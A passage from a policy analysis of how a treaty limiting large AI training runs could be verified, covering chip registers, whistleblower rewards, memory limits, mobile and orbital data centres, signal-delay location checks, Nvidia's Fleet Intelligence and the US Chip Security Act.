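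The estimates for large runs are also the least certain. Rahman based the main efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. The simulation also assumes unlimited fresh training data and sites that always report on time. Rahman considers the basic conclusion robust but sees substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ FLOP.

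The two-year period matters too. A slow project can become pointless if someone who starts later with better chips, better algorithms or a larger budget overtakes it. The longest worthwhile run is roughly

*T* = 1 / (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ)

where *g*ₕ, *g*ₛ and *g*ᵢ are the continuous annual growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and investment. At recent rates, *T* is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow all three, which extends *T* to about two years. So a treaty that succeeds in slowing AI progress gives a cheat more time to finish. Rahman says that even six-month runs would exceed the relevant thresholds, though the models would be less capable.

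However, the technology is improving quickly. Rahman originally assumed in the simulation that developers could compress each exchange 16-fold, then raised the figure to 150 after the Covenant results came out. Progress in algorithms may also let the cheaper runs on the list achieve a given capability.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a more sweeping objection by Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing. Mueller argues that controlling it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, and calls that unrealistic at best. The survey also warns that large training runs might stop being physically detectable within a decade. Mueller's objection is strong against a rule meant to cover every capable computer but weaker against one limited to the largest runs, because a project that needs billions of dollars' worth of specialised chips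 leaves traces well before training starts.

### Finding people and purchases

Rahman rates six counter-measures by how well they would work against companies or other private groups, and against states:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
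| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern is plausible. The recommended measures are meant to detect chips, purchases and people, and scattering the machines increases the number of all three. The researcher rates none of the measures better than medium against a state, and verification is hardest between rival states.

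A chip register helps because scattered training wastes computing and so needs more chips. Registration also makes violations easier to prove. An inspector who finds 16 H100s in a warehouse may not be able to show that they belong to a larger project. If the law requires owners to register every AI chip, the inspector only has to show that these chips are not in the register. Gaps in the register still matter, since about a million chips may remain untraced and a 10²⁵ run would need only several hundred of them.

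Lowering the limit on cluster size would force a cheat to use more sites, but it would also burden small laboratories and companies. Rahman instead recommends a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the same as in the version of the draft treaty described earlier. Without a memory limit, someone could fit larger models into each site by choosing older chips with a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman estimates that this limit would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ run by about 50% and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

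A rule could also apply to everything an owner holds, wherever it is. An organisation with 30 sites of 16 H100s each would then have to declare 480 chips, even though every site is below the limit. As with adding up a customer's cloud accounts, the owner could evade this by buying through several companies. Rahman compares the tactic to splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules, which investigators have long experience detecting. Investigators could compare a company's purchases of chips, servers and electrical equipment with the sites it has declared.

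Whistleblowers become more useful as a project spreads out. Workers have to buy, install and repair equipment at every site, and any of them could report it. If each person who knows about a project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 18% for a team of 20 and 95% for a team of 300. In practice, though, the workers' choices are not independent, and some workers may know only about their own site. Rahman gives this method a low rating against states because a programme run by one country can't easily reach people inside another country's secret project.

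The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that they would receive 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information. BIS would have to set up a secure reporting system within 120 days and open a formal investigation of credible reports within 60 days. Employers would be barred from retaliating. The bill still needed the House's approval when the Senate passed it. It covers illegal exports, not secret training, but Rahman suggests a similar scheme for unauthorised training runs.

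Inspectors can follow up such reports with short-notice inspections, since equipment and records at one site may reveal others. Rahman recommends inspecting the suspected sites at the same time, because training can continue when some sites drop out.

### Containers, ships and satellites

The equipment maker Vertiv already sells a containerised data centre with enough power and cooling for about 100 H100s, and prefabricated units ten times as powerful also exist. Most of these data centres probably stay where the buyer installs them, because they need a large power supply and a network connection. But the owner can disconnect a container and move it by lorry, which makes the address in a register less reliable.

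Floating data centres are less common. Nautilus Data Technologies opened one in 2021 on a barge moored at Stockton, California. In 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and the energy company Kinetics announced plans to convert a ship into a data centre, due to open in 2027. Such vessels would usually work in port, where they can get power and fast connections, so port authorities could include them in a register. At sea, a ship would need its own generators and a satellite link. Large ships on international voyages already have to broadcast their identity and position, but not what chips they carry.

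Computing in orbit is still experimental. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 in November 2025, and Google has announced plans for two prototype satellites by early 2027. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) notes that training a large language model involves hundreds of thousands of chips running continuously, typically for several months. A hundred H100s alone would need about as much power as the International Space Station's solar panels supply.

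Orbital data centres would be hard to inspect but also hard to hide, since other countries can see launches and track satellites. States that belong to the UN's registration convention must register the objects they launch, though they don't have to list the chips inside. Inspectors would have to count the chips before launch and treat the satellite as a sealed unit afterwards. That would be easier than searching for unmarked containers on the ground.

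### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A register gives a chip's approved location, and a delay check can test whether the chip is still near it. A landmark, which is a trusted computer with a known position, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The landmark measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

No signal can travel faster than light, and in optical fibre it covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after time *t*, the chip's distance *d* is at most

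*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

where *v* is the signal's speed. The division by two is necessary because the signal makes the trip twice. A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore means that the chip is at most about 100 km away. A reply to Singapore within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km, which rules out mainland China. Several landmarks can narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

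Delay can only prove that a chip is within a certain distance. Cable detours and slow equipment can make a nearby chip appear far away, but a distant chip can't reply fast enough to appear nearby. If part of the route uses radio, a cautious verifier would assume the speed of light in air, which increases the limit for a 1-millisecond round trip to 150 km. The method may therefore show which country a chip is in, but it won't usually identify a building. It would be less reliable near borders, and couldn't distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

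The check is of little use for a ship with a satellite link. A round trip through a geostationary satellite takes almost half a second, long enough for a signal to travel more than 70,000 km each way, so the delay doesn't rule out anywhere on Earth. Links through low-orbit satellites are much faster, but a reply in 30 milliseconds still only places the ship within a radius of about 4,500 km.

The check locates the chip's key rather than the chip itself, so it fails if someone can copy the key or separate it from the processor. Chips also can't respond when they are switched off or disconnected. This may be innocent if only a few chips are affected, but Rahman argues that a large number becoming unresponsive at once would itself be a warning. Older chips without the necessary firmware could remain outside the system for as long as they work.

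Nvidia already sells a partial version, Fleet Intelligence, which checks chips' locations using data from the server and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the company announced that neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software. The system covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips.

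TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software sends its readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will take effect or exactly how it will check locations during audits. It also plans physical inspections but, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, hasn't disclosed penalties for customers who refuse to comply.

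### The Chip Security Act

The American bill that may make such checks compulsory is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one or published the final text.

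The March version of the Chip Security Act does not itself require location verification, although a release from the House committee on China emphasised it, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, but inspections, company statements or location signals could all qualify. ZDNet Korea reports that this version also does not compel companies to build tracking or remote shut-off into their chips, and lets the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements. Eastland describes the choice as one between location tracking and inventory monitoring. The department's decision could lead to a delay check on every chip or to occasional visits from an auditor with a list of serial numbers.

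Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March text refers to "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. An operator who knows the date could bring chips back in time to be counted. Rehman has no legal training, but this point agrees with decades of arms control practice. The department could fix the problem by requiring unannounced visits in the detailed rules. Rehman also criticises the deadline, which gives the department up to a year to introduce the requirement.

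The industry's position on feasibility has shifted. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The company's later announcement about Fleet Intelligence supports his account, at least for newer chips and cooperative customers, but it does not show that the method would work against a smuggler who controls the building.

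The act also covers only exported chips and is meant to prevent their diversion to countries such as China. It would not create a register of chips inside the United States or show what a chip in its permitted location is computing.

### Which missile rules carry over?

Road-mobile missiles posed a similar problem under START I, and three of the treaty's rules would suit a mobile data centre. Each container would have a declared home site. Its owner would report when it left, where it was going and when it arrived. The container and its chips would have identifiers that inspectors could compare with the register.

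Under these rules, a container is in violation if it is away from its home site without notice or if its chips report from the wrong country, so inspectors don't need to prove what a missing container has been computing. A tamper-evident seal would help show that the contents match the list. A sealed container would then be a better unit to audit than an ordinary cluster, because it has a clear boundary and a lasting identity, and nobody can add chips to it unnoticed.

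START I also depended on being able to recognise missile launchers by satellite. A container of AI chips looks like millions of other containers, so a register is much less likely to help inspectors catch an undeclared one. They would have to find it by tracing chip sales or through a whistleblower. Chips are also easier to remove than missiles, so inspectors would have to check the contents as well as the container.

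The draft treaty's 14-day notice period would need some adjustment. It is reasonable when a company moves servers to another data centre, but too long for a container that supports disaster relief. The parties could allow such a unit to move within a declared area and have the operator report each new position within hours. A ship could have a home port, with inspections before departure and after return. Inspections wouldn't reveal what its chips did at sea, so the parties might also require operators to keep large clusters on ships switched off outside approved ports.
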